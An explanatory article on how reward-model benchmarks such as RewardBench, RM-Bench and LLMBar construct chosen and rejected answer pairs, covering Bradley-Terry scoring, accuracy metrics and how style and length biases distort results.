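# How Reward Model Benchmarks Build Their Chosen and Rejected Answers

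## What is a comparison item, and what does accuracy on it measure?

A reward model, usually a converted language model, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect the answer's quality. Chatbot developers want one because nobody knows how to define "a helpful reply" with a formula, but most people can look at two replies and pick the one they prefer. A reward model generalises from these choices to replies that no person has looked at. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes as a necessary but opaque tool behind ChatGPT and Claude.

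*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of the scores into data selection, policy training and inference. In data selection, a developer samples many answers and trains the language model further on those with the highest scores. In policy training, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation shifts the language model being trained, called the "policy", towards answers that score well. At inference, after training, a system can draw N answers to a question and return the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the generating model's weights unchanged (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

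Trying out a reward model in any of these ways takes a lot of computing, so developers usually test it on a benchmark first. The benchmark consists of comparison items, each with a prompt, two or more candidate answers, and a label marking one answer as the best. That answer is the chosen one, the others are rejected, and an item with two answers is a pair. The reward model passes the item if it scores the chosen answer above every rejected one. Testing on benchmarks is still standard. For example, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reports accuracy on five such benchmarks alongside its tests of best-of-N sampling and policy training.

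### From preferences to scores

The training data for a reward model has the same shape as the test: a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The usual way to get from there to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Suppose that every item i in a contest has a hidden strength pᵢ greater than zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so write each one as e raised to an unrestricted score r. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, this gives

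P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). It is 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 3.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points lower. The reward model is usually a language model with one small linear layer added, which converts the internal state at the answer's last token into a single number.

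The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4.48 has no meaning by itself. The training loss also never compares answers to different prompts, so a different constant could be added to each prompt's scores without changing the loss. This is one reason benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt rather than, for example, a good poem with a mediocre proof.

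Some reward models are instead generative, meaning that a language model writes out a verdict, either naming the better answer or grading each one. Others are implicit and come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate scorer. An implicit model scores answer y to prompt x as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π(y|x) is the trained model's probability of writing the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability before that training, and β is a constant. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when their scores are compared. All these designs can order two answers, so the same test can cover them all.

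### Scoring one item

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and distracting style, opens with an example about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat in the sealed box "both alive and dead until observed". A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave it 4.48. The second answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition", which makes it false, and it scored 4.47. The third answer, which keeps the false word and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

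If these three answers form two pairs, the reward model gets the first pair right, because it scores the chosen answer 4.48 and the rejected answer 4.47. It gets the second pair wrong, because the other rejected answer scores 4.66, so its accuracy is 50%. If the three answers instead form one item with two rejected answers, the chosen answer has to outscore both, and the same scores give an accuracy of zero.

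In a Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.01 would mean a preference probability of 50.2%, which is almost a coin toss. But URM's gaps are not strictly log-odds, because Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained it to predict ratings of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and then combined these in a weighted sum. URM is not a weak model, since their version built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 89.9% on RewardBench, the benchmark of Lambert and colleagues. Liu and colleagues chose the cat example to illustrate a failure, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

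Accuracy is the share of items passed:

accuracy = (number of items on which r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected) for every rejected answer) / (number of items)

Definitions of accuracy differ slightly on ties. Liu and colleagues require the chosen score to be strictly higher, while *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half a point when the two scores are equal. The difference hardly matters for a scorer with many decimal places, but it does for a language model that grades answers from 1 to 10 and often gives both the same grade. Generative judges that see both answers at once also tend to favor whichever comes first (or second), so *ToolRM* (2025), which tests reward models on calls to software tools, runs every pair twice, swapping the order the second time.

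The chance level, which is the accuracy of random scoring, is 50% for pairs and 25% for items with four answers, so 60% is poor on pairs but respectable on four-answer items. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, the same reward model gets 84% on pairs and 61% on items with one winner and several losers, but these figures are not directly comparable. Accuracy can also fall well below chance. Lambert and colleagues report a model that got 17.4% on a subset of 92 pairs. Random scoring would almost never do that badly, so the model must have consistently rewarded something in the rejected answers.

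### Accuracy records only the order

A reward model passes a comparison item when it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that, in Bradley-Terry terms, this is equivalent to giving the chosen answer a probability above 0.5. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a probability of 0.51 earns the same point as one of 0.99, and a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one.

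Accuracy counts the pairs a reward model gets wrong but ignores the size of each error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares two ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. On RewardBench, the standard Bradley-Terry version got 433 pairs wrong, while the alternative, which also learns from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, got 282 wrong. The average margin on the wrong pairs also fell from 3.827 to 0.501, which accuracy does not measure. These margins may not be directly comparable, because different training losses can stretch or compress the whole range of scores, and a model whose scores all lie close together will have small error margins regardless. Still, the general criticism that accuracy ignores the size of errors seems right. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some wrong orderings do no harm in policy training, or even help,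 but accuracy counts them all equally. Its harm-weighted versions of accuracy usually tracked the trained model's performance better, though the correlation could still be weak.

### Prompt, answers, label

Whoever builds an item has to decide where the prompt comes from, who or what writes the answers, and what determines which answer is labeled as chosen. Benchmarks combine these choices in many ways, which vary even within a single benchmark.

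| Items | Prompt | Answers | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, code | An existing coding benchmark | GPT-4o, sampled several times | Unit tests |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | An existing mathematics benchmark | GPT-4o, sampled several times | The known final answer |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | An existing chat benchmark | GPT-4o, which also inserts factual errors for the rejected answer | Human annotators, who check both answers |
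| Malik and colleagues, precise instructions | A real user's question plus an added constraint, such as avoiding a letter | Language models, trying to comply | A small program that checks the constraint |
| Malik and colleagues, factuality | A real user's question | Language models, some of them under orders to make subtle errors | Two language models, which must agree |

These decisions constrain one another. A benchmark that uses unit tests to label answers needs prompts that ask for code, so it will not measure qualities such as tact. One that takes its questions from ordinary users has a more realistic mixture of prompts, but a person or a model must judge most of the answers. Each kind of label can also be wrong in its own way. Unit tests pass faulty code if they do not cover the fault. A program that checks for a forbidden letter does not check whether the answer is otherwise good,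 so Malik and colleagues also read those items by hand. When a language model decides the label, the benchmark may count an answer as correct because the model missed its errors.

Distrust of labels is also the main reason dedicated benchmarks appeared in 2024. Until then, researchers checking reward models mostly reused held-out data from earlier RLHF projects, such as Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons or OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The annotators of that data had disagreed so often that accuracy tended to level off between 60 and 70%, and newer preference datasets had no test set. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench around pairs with a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or a false statement. They expect a good reward model to choose the verified better answer every time, which is reasonable only if the label is beyond dispute. They kept the older test sets as a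 fifth section of the benchmark at half weight, citing their noise and lack of clearly defined tasks.

### The same model on different items

A reward model's accuracy depends on the items used to measure it, so a statement such as "this reward model is 84% accurate" is incomplete unless it names them. In the RewardBench results, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 99.4% on the Chat section and 65.1% on the Chat Hard section, although both consist of pairs and have a chance level of 50%. Its overall score of 83.6% is a weighted average over all five sections, and different weights would have produced a different score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) formally defines accuracy only relative to a distribution over pairs of answers, and warns that an estimate from benchmark pairs may mislead when the answers encountered in training look different.

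Part of the difference between the two sections is the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. RewardBench takes some of its pairs from MT Bench, a chat test in which answers are rated out of ten. The easiest subset pairs answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, while the subset in Chat Hard pairs 7s and 8s with 5s and 6s. A wide gap makes an item easy, and a benchmark with too many easy items measures little. *ToolRM* rebuilt an existing test of tool calls because strong reward models could easily identify its rejected answers.

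A pair can also be difficult when the gap in quality between its answers is not narrow. Starling-RM-34B, another model in the RewardBench results, got 91.9% of the close MT Bench pairs right but only 31.3% of a set of 134 pairs in which the rejected answer responds to a similar but different prompt. An answer to the wrong question is plainly worse, so the gap in those pairs is not small. Difficulty evidently depends on what the rejected answer looks like as well as how bad it is.

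Nor is a hard item necessarily an informative one. Discrimination is how well an item, or a set of items, separates better reward models from worse ones. The term comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains the idea with exam questions, each of which has a difficulty and a sharpness with which it separates strong students from weak ones. In the common two-parameter version,

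P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the student or model, b is the difficulty of the item and a is its discrimination. Suppose that two reward models sit half a unit below and half a unit above an item's difficulty. If a is 2, they pass with probabilities of 27% and 73%, and the item says a good deal about which is better. If a is 0.2, the figures are 47.5% and 52.5%, and it says almost nothing, although its difficulty is the same.

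An item doesn't help rank models if they all pass it or all guess on it. A wrongly labeled item is worse, because the better reward models prefer the answer that really is better and are marked wrong. The item's discrimination is then negative, but in a table of accuracies it just looks hard. Benchmark makers have begun to check for such problems after the benchmarks are built. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ran 114 models, six of them dedicated reward models, on 20,986 multiple-choice items from benchmarks including RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. It sorted the items into those with a correct label, those with a wrong label, and those where the better answer is a matter of taste.

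## How are pairs built that differ in correctness while style is held fixed?

When a strong language model writes the chosen answer and a weak one writes the rejected answer, a reward model can choose correctly by recognising the stronger model's writing, without detecting the weaker model's errors. The same can happen when a person writes one answer and a model writes the other. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, where the chosen answers put the final result in a LaTeX box and the rejected answers put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that favoured boxes would do well on those pairs.

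One way to hold style fixed is to have the same model write both answers and arrange for one of them to be wrong. Liu and colleagues built most of RM-Bench this way. They also rewrote every answer in three styles to test reward models on pairs where the wrong answer looks better.

### A right answer and a wrong answer from the same model

RM-Bench has 1,327 items: 129 in chat, 441 in safety, 529 in mathematics and 228 in code. The chat prompts come from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions for testing chatbots. Liu and colleagues removed 286 prompts unrelated to facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?", which left 519. They had GPT-4o answer each of these and then insert a factual error into its own answer. Human annotators checked that the first version was correct and that the second contained an error. The researchers dropped any prompt that failed either check,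 which left about a quarter of the 519.

Reported counts of the benchmark's chat items differ. The dataset statistics give 129, as does *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which uses the benchmark to correct a reward model's biases. But the running text of the original paper gives 183, and its chat scores are fractions that are possible with 183 items but not with 129. The chat results at release therefore probably include items left out of the count of 129.

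For mathematics and code, the incorrect answers can come from a model's own mistakes, so nobody has to plant an error. Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o several times on each problem, at a setting that makes its answers vary, and kept one answer that passed the final-answer check or the unit tests and one that failed. One code problem asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The chosen program treats halves as a special case. The rejected program calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and so returns 14. Both programs are tidy and come with a confident explanation.

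If GPT-4o solved a problem every time or never, it produced no pair, and the problem dropped out. This selects for problems at the edge of its ability. Suppose that it solves a problem with probability p on each of k independent attempts. The probability of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose GPT-4o attempts each problem ten times. The chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect answer is 99.8% for a problem it solves half the time, but only 9.6% for one it solves 99% of the time. Of 984 code prompts, 228 gave a usable pair. For mathematics, the paper starts with 447 prompts but ends with 529 items, so either some prompts gave more than one pair or one of the numbers is wrong.

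In 157 of the safety items, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The chosen answer is a helpful reply from GPT-4o, and the rejected answer is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful, the chosen answer is GPT-4o's refusal, and the rejected answer complies. Liu and colleagues took the harmful answers from an uncensored 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3.1 because GPT-4o would not reliably write them.

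### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with headings, bold type and lists in Markdown, a formatting language. Liu and colleagues treated these original answers as the most elaborate style. They then had GPT-4o remove the Markdown without changing the content, to get a detailed answer in plain text, and summarise that version to get a concise one. They did this for both the chosen and the rejected answer, so each item has six answers. The table shows their average length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, with the chosen answer first.

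| Domain | Items | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

A detailed chat answer is about nine times as long as its concise version, but a detailed code answer is only about a quarter longer, because a model that summarises the text around a program does not shorten the program itself much.

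Liu and colleagues compare each of the three chosen answers with each of the three rejected ones and arrange the nine comparisons per item in a 3×3 matrix. Normal is the average accuracy on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy is the average accuracy on the three comparisons in which the chosen answer is more elaborate, and Hard is the average on the three in which the rejected answer is more elaborate. The overall score averages all nine.

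The item about Schrödinger's cat, with superposition in the chosen answers and entanglement in the rejected ones, shows how this works. Imagine a reward model that gives the chosen answers 2.0 in the concise style, 3.0 in the detailed style and 3.4 with Markdown, and gives the rejected answers 1.5, 2.5 and 2.9. (These scores are invented.)

| | Rejected, concise (1.5) | Rejected, detailed (2.5) | Rejected, Markdown (2.9) |
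|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen, concise (2.0)** | Normal: pass | Hard: fail | Hard: fail |
| **Chosen, detailed (3.0)** | Easy: pass | Normal: pass | Hard: pass |
| **Chosen, Markdown (3.4)** | Easy: pass | Easy: pass | Normal: pass |

The item's scores are 100% on Easy, 100% on Normal and 33% on Hard, or 78% overall. In every style, this reward model scores the right answer half a point above the wrong one. But it also scores a detailed answer one point above a concise one, so a wrong detailed answer beats a right concise one. Markdown adds only 0.4 to a detailed answer, so the model passes the Hard comparison between a right detailed answer and a wrong one with Markdown.

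More generally, let d be the lead that a right answer has over a wrong one in the same style, and let b be the extra score for the more elaborate of two styles. If the two effects simply add up, the reward model passes

- a Normal comparison when d > 0
- an Easy comparison when d > −b
- a Hard comparison when d > b

Real scores need not add up so neatly, but the inequalities are a useful guide to reading the results.

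### What the first results showed

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and the best averaged about 70%. This selection shows some very different patterns that can't be seen in the overall ranking.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
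| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| SteerLM-70B | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 52.5 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

Model size did not help much. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, scored slightly below two models with 8 billion. FsfairX scored 99.4% on RewardBench's Chat section, but on RM-Bench's chat items it scored 72.1% when both answers had the same style and 18.6% on the Hard comparisons.

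The leading model's 46.6% on Hard is slightly below chance. A score of exactly 50% would be ambiguous, because the reward model could be choosing at random, or it could be detecting the error in some pairs and preferring the rejected answer's style in others. A score clearly below 50%, like the 17.4% that one model got on a RewardBench subset, rules out random choice. RM-Bench deliberately makes the rejected answers in Hard comparisons longer or more heavily formatted, so style probably explains below-chance scores there.

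In the last two rows of the table, SteerLM-70B and the Tulu model both average around 52%. SteerLM-70B is near 50% on every split, while the Tulu model gets 87.0% on Easy and 15.5% on Hard. The Tulu model's results are close to those of a scorer that ignores correctness and always favours the more elaborate answer. Such a scorer would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, and its average would be 50%, the same as for random scoring.

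Skywork's Hard scores in chat, mathematics and code are much stronger evidence of bias than its overall 46.6%, which is only 3.4 points below chance. It scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, but over 89% on both kinds of safety item. Without safety, its Hard score would be about 31%. Even if each of the 529 mathematics items counts as only one observation, random scoring has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so 28.4% is about ten standard errors below chance.

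Safety scores also raise the overall averages. Skywork averages 70.1% overall but 61.5% without safety, scoring 95.7% in safety, 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code. The models did badly in code even when style was not a factor. Nemotron had the best Normal score in code, at 60.5%, and most models scored between 50% and 58%.

For each of four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model (a classifier) with a DPO model trained on the same data. The DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher. Without the reference model, π_ref in the formula for the implicit score, all four DPO models scored lower than the classifiers. This is likely because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so with nothing to offset this, long answers get low scores whatever they contain.

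These figures are from October 2024. Reward models have since reached 96.0% overall and 93.5% on Hard, according to a 2026 table that *Patterning in Practice* reproduces. The same table gives different scores for some of the old models. InternLM2-20B-Reward, for example, scored 50.7% on Hard at release but 62.8% in the later table, with no explanation given. The dataset might have been revised, or the model might have been run differently. Either way, small differences between models in the original results do not deserve much weight.

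### Hard accuracy mixes two failures

A reward model can fail a Hard comparison because the error doesn't lower the rejected answer's score (d is zero or negative), or because the error lowers the score by less than the style raises it (d is positive but smaller than b). These two faults need different fixes, and the Hard score alone cannot distinguish them.

In mathematics, Skywork scores 65.9% on Normal, so it gives the right answer the higher score in about two thirds of the same-style comparisons. Its 28.4% on Hard means that differences in style reverse many of those correct judgments. In code, where it scores 56.9% on Normal, the model seems to miss most of the errors even when the styles match, so its preference depends on style when they differ.

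Liu and colleagues also found evidence that some of the failure is about correctness. Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, so one can look at the correctness scores alone. If length were the only problem, these scores should separate cleanly between right and wrong answers. They did so only in safety, and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

A reward model can also do well on Hard because it dislikes long answers. A scorer that always favoured the plainer answer would get 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct leans this way. It got 80.3% on Hard in chat but only 72.9% on Easy, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. The two models with the highest overall Hard scores at release, 69.6% and 69.4%, scored only 63.0% and 67.6% on Normal, well below Skywork's 74.7%, so choosing a reward model by its Hard score would have meant choosing one that was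 worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Patterning in Practice* reports a direct experiment on this, though from a single training run. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, then retrained it with the training pairs reweighted by length alone. Within a middle range of length differences, pairs with a longer chosen answer counted for less and pairs with a longer rejected answer counted for more. Accuracy rose from 42.0 to 72.0% on Hard, but fell from 70.0 to 66.7% on Normal and from 87.6 to 46.3% on Easy. The new model had mostly swapped a preference for long answers for a preference for short ones, and was no better at finding errors.

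High accuracy on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits is good evidence that a reward model responds to content. A large gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, in either direction, is evidence of a style preference, and low Normal accuracy is evidence that the model misses the errors. Most leaderboards average the three scores, which hides these differences.

The Hard labels are also open to question. The annotators checked each chat answer for factual accuracy, but Liu and colleagues do not describe anyone comparing a concise correct answer with a detailed one containing a single error. A 40-token summary is free of errors partly because it contains so little. For a mathematics problem with a wrong final answer, the label seems beyond dispute. For a chat question, some readers might reasonably find the 400-token answer more useful despite the error, and a reward model that scored it higher would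 be marked wrong. The benchmark's rule that correctness outranks detail is defensible, but it is a choice, and it matters most in chat, where the difference in length is greatest.

### Where the control for style is incomplete

When the same model writes both answers, they share a vocabulary and a set of habits. This removes the most obvious shortcut for a reward model, which is to judge the answers by their writers' styles, but the answers may still differ in more than correctness.

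The clearest exception is the set of 284 harmful safety prompts, where GPT-4o writes the refusal and a much smaller model writes the harmful reply. A reward model could pass these items by recognising GPT-4o, but the difference between refusing and complying is so large that it probably determines which reply scores higher. Skywork scored 98.9% on Easy, 98.8% on Normal and 97.2% on Hard for these items, so style hardly affected it. The items are therefore a poor test of sensitivity to subtle errors, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

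On the harmless safety prompts, a scorer could do well just by marking down apologies, because the instructions for writing overcautious refusals include a stock apology to open with. The same scorer would do badly on the harmful prompts, where refusing is the right answer, so using both kinds of prompt gives some protection.

These items also tie length to content in a way that restyling cannot undo, since a helpful answer is naturally longer than a refusal. *Patterning in Practice* encountered this problem with its main method, which reweights training pairs by their estimated effect on the RM-Bench losses. Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points on average over five runs, but accuracy on Easy for the harmless safety prompts fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was a much longer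 reply, so discouraging length in the reweighted data also discouraged helpfulness. Restoring the normal weights of those pairs recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

In chat, the detailed rejected answers average 406 tokens and the detailed chosen ones 351, so the wrong answers are about 16% longer on average, even though the comparison is supposed to hold style fixed. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will therefore lose some Normal points in chat. In mathematics and code the average lengths are nearly equal, perhaps because both answers are ordinary attempts at the problem, whereas in chat GPT-4o wrote one answer freely and was told to get something wrong in the other. Individual pairs in mathematics and code may still differ in length.

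Restyling can also change an answer's content and length. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but the chosen safety answers shrank from 385 to 172 tokens, far more than removing formatting marks would explain. In the cat item, the Markdown version of the chosen answer explains the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer. The plain-text version leaves out the apparatus and adds that the experiment is metaphorical. A comparison between plain text and Markdown therefore tests length and content along with formatting. Only the concise versions of this item come close to the ideal, since they are identical except for the word "superposition" or "entanglement".

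A rewrite can also make an error easier or harder to spot. In the rounding problem, the detailed versions of the rejected answer falsely state that Python's rounding function sends halves away from zero. The concise version keeps the faulty program but drops that statement, so spotting the error requires knowing how the function behaves. In the paper's mathematics example, the task is to find where tan(arccos(x²)) is defined, and the wrong answer excludes x = 1 when it should exclude x = 0. The detailed version correctly states that arccos(0) = π/2, which contradicts its conclusion and exposes the mistake. The concise version omits that statement.

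At worst, a 40-token summary could omit the error. Both concise answers would then be correct, and the label between them would be arbitrary. The concise rejected answer appears in one Normal comparison and two Easy ones, so omitting the error would lower those scores but not Hard. An error introduced into the concise chosen answer would lower Normal and Hard. Liu and colleagues write that annotators verified answers in all domains, but they do not describe a separate check after restyling or say that they reran the unit tests on rewritten code, so it is unclear how often either problem occurs. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 or 60 points between Easy and Hard, but they could easily matter for differences of a few points between good models.

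Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark varies only length and Markdown, while reward models have other biases. One of the Tulu models strongly preferred code without any explanation, and the researchers suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also raise scores. They also considered whether relying on GPT-4o could favour reward models derived from it. None of the models they tested was derived from GPT-4o, and they planned to add answers from Gemini, Llama and Claude models. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, a general preference for its prose should not decide many items anyway. The greater risk is that a reward model that handles GPT-4o's errors well may do worse on another model's errors.

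The RM-Bench researchers support their design mainly by comparing benchmark scores with training results. Using four reward models and the language models trained with them, they found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, against 0.21 for RewardBench. This is encouraging but much weaker than the "strong" correlation in the paper's abstract. The p-value is 0.07, and four reward models are too few to tell 0.55 from 0.21 with any confidence. The researchers also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code. Their reason is that code answers mostly share one style, but they could have chosen differently.

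### Fixing style by editing one program

RewardBench has a simpler way of holding style fixed in its code pairs. It takes them from HumanEvalPack, a collection of programming problems that each have a correct and a buggy solution. There are 164 pairs in each of six languages (C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust), or 984 in total. RM-Bench also starts from 984 code prompts from HumanEvalPack, so the two benchmarks use much the same problems and differ mainly in how they produce the wrong answer.

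If the bug is a change of one or two tokens, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus, the two programs have the same length, layout and variable names. This controls style better than RM-Bench does and needs no rewriting by a language model. The bug is almost the only difference a reward model can use to tell the programs apart. However, such pairs cover only faults that fit into a small edit, not programs that take a wrong approach from the start. They also have no counterpart to RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, so they cannot show whether a reward model would still choose the correct program if the buggy one came with a longer and more polished explanation.

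RewardBench's code pairs seem easier to judge than RM-Bench's, even though the two programs in each RewardBench pair are nearly identical. FsfairX scored 86.4% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which weights code and mathematics equally, so it must have scored at least 72.8% on the code pairs even if it got every mathematics pair right. On RM-Bench's code items, it scored 54.1% when both answers had the same style, barely better than guessing.

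Several things could explain this difference. RM-Bench surrounds its programs with explanatory text, and the explanation of a wrong program can be as persuasive as that of a right one. It also keeps only problems that GPT-4o sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which excludes those it always solved. Finally, its wrong programs contain natural errors that a model made while generating a solution. These presumably resemble correct code, while a bug that someone inserts into a finished program may stand out from the lines around it.

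## Can a good answer to the wrong question serve as the rejected answer?

A rejected answer doesn't need to contain an error. If a user asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, an explanation of the general formula may be true and well written, but it leaves out the number the user wanted. A benchmark maker can easily produce such an answer by taking a good answer to a slightly different prompt and pairing it with the original one.

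Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built much of LLMBar this way. LLMBar is a set of 419 pairs for testing language models that act as judges. They wanted labels that do not depend on taste, and whether an answer does what the prompt asks is less a matter of opinion. In two earlier datasets, human annotators had agreed with each other on only 63% and 66% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce 50%.

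### How LLMBar builds its pairs

LLMBar has 100 Natural pairs, which the researchers took from existing preference data and edited heavily, and 319 adversarial pairs in four sets.

| Set | Pairs | Source of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An existing answer to a similar prompt from the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT, answering a version of the prompt that GPT-4 has altered |
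| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to answer the original prompt unhelpfully |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers, by hand |

The wrong-question recipe belongs to Neighbor and GPTInst. For each prompt I in a dataset D, the Neighbor method picks

I′ = the prompt I″ in D with the highest sim(I, I″), subject to sim(I, I″) < ε

where sim measures how close two prompts are in meaning and ε is a cap. Without the cap, the search would often return a paraphrase, whose answer would suit the original prompt too. A fairly weak model, LLaMA-7B, then writes the chosen answer to I. The rejected answer is the one that the dataset already holds for I′, which a stronger model or a person wrote. In the cube example, LLaMA-7B answered 144, which is wrong, so the researchers changed it to 96. The rejected answer is a short explanation that ends in the formula 6s².

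For GPTInst, GPT-4 must write a new prompt that is closely related to the original and whose correct answer looks right for the original but is wrong. For example, one user asked what "smaller fish to fry" means, and GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger". ChatGPT then explained the familiar idiom, and its explanation serves as the rejected answer. The chosen answer explains the odd phrase that the user asked about.

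GPT-4's alterations are repetitive, as Zeng and colleagues note, and some are so small that a good answer to either version of the question would also answer the other. In one of their examples, GPT-4 changed a question about why people feel remorse over actions they see as immoral into one about why people feel guilt over behaviour they believe is unethical.

Someone therefore has to check the labels this method produces. The researchers read every pair and corrected or discarded the bad ones. Two members of the team who had not curated the data then each labelled the same 80 randomly drawn pairs, choosing the answer that better followed the instruction. They agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. That is far better than 63%, although both annotators were co-authors. The agreement supports the labels as judgments about following instructions, but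 it does not show that every user would prefer a bare "96" to the formula.

### Why scores fall below chance

RewardBench's Chat Hard section consists of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 close pairs from MT Bench. Lambert and colleagues reported these accuracies on the LLMBar sets in 2024:

| Reward model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
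| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |
| UltraRM-13b | 85.0 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 53.2 | 43.5 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 75.0 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 51.1 | 47.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 74.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 53.2 | 45.7 |

Starling loses 60 points between Natural and Neighbor. Its 31.3% on Neighbor and Zephyr's 17.4% on GPTInst are both too far below 50% to be bad luck. (GPTOut and Manual are so small that most of their scores are indistinguishable from 50%.)

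As in RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, a reward model passes when d > b, where d is now the chosen answer's extra score for addressing the right question and b is the rejected answer's extra score for polish. In Neighbor, a weak model usually wrote the chosen answer and a stronger writer the rejected one, so b tends to be large. A reward model that gives little weight to the exact question will then fail most pairs, which is worse than chance. A rough check for relevance doesn't help much, because an answer about bigger fish shares nearly all its vocabulary with a question about smaller ones.

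The selection of pairs makes this worse. Zeng and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each adversarial candidate from ChatGPT-based judges and dropped the candidate if most verdicts were right. The remaining pairs are therefore disproportionately ones that these judges got wrong, and a reward model with similar preferences is likely to get them wrong too.

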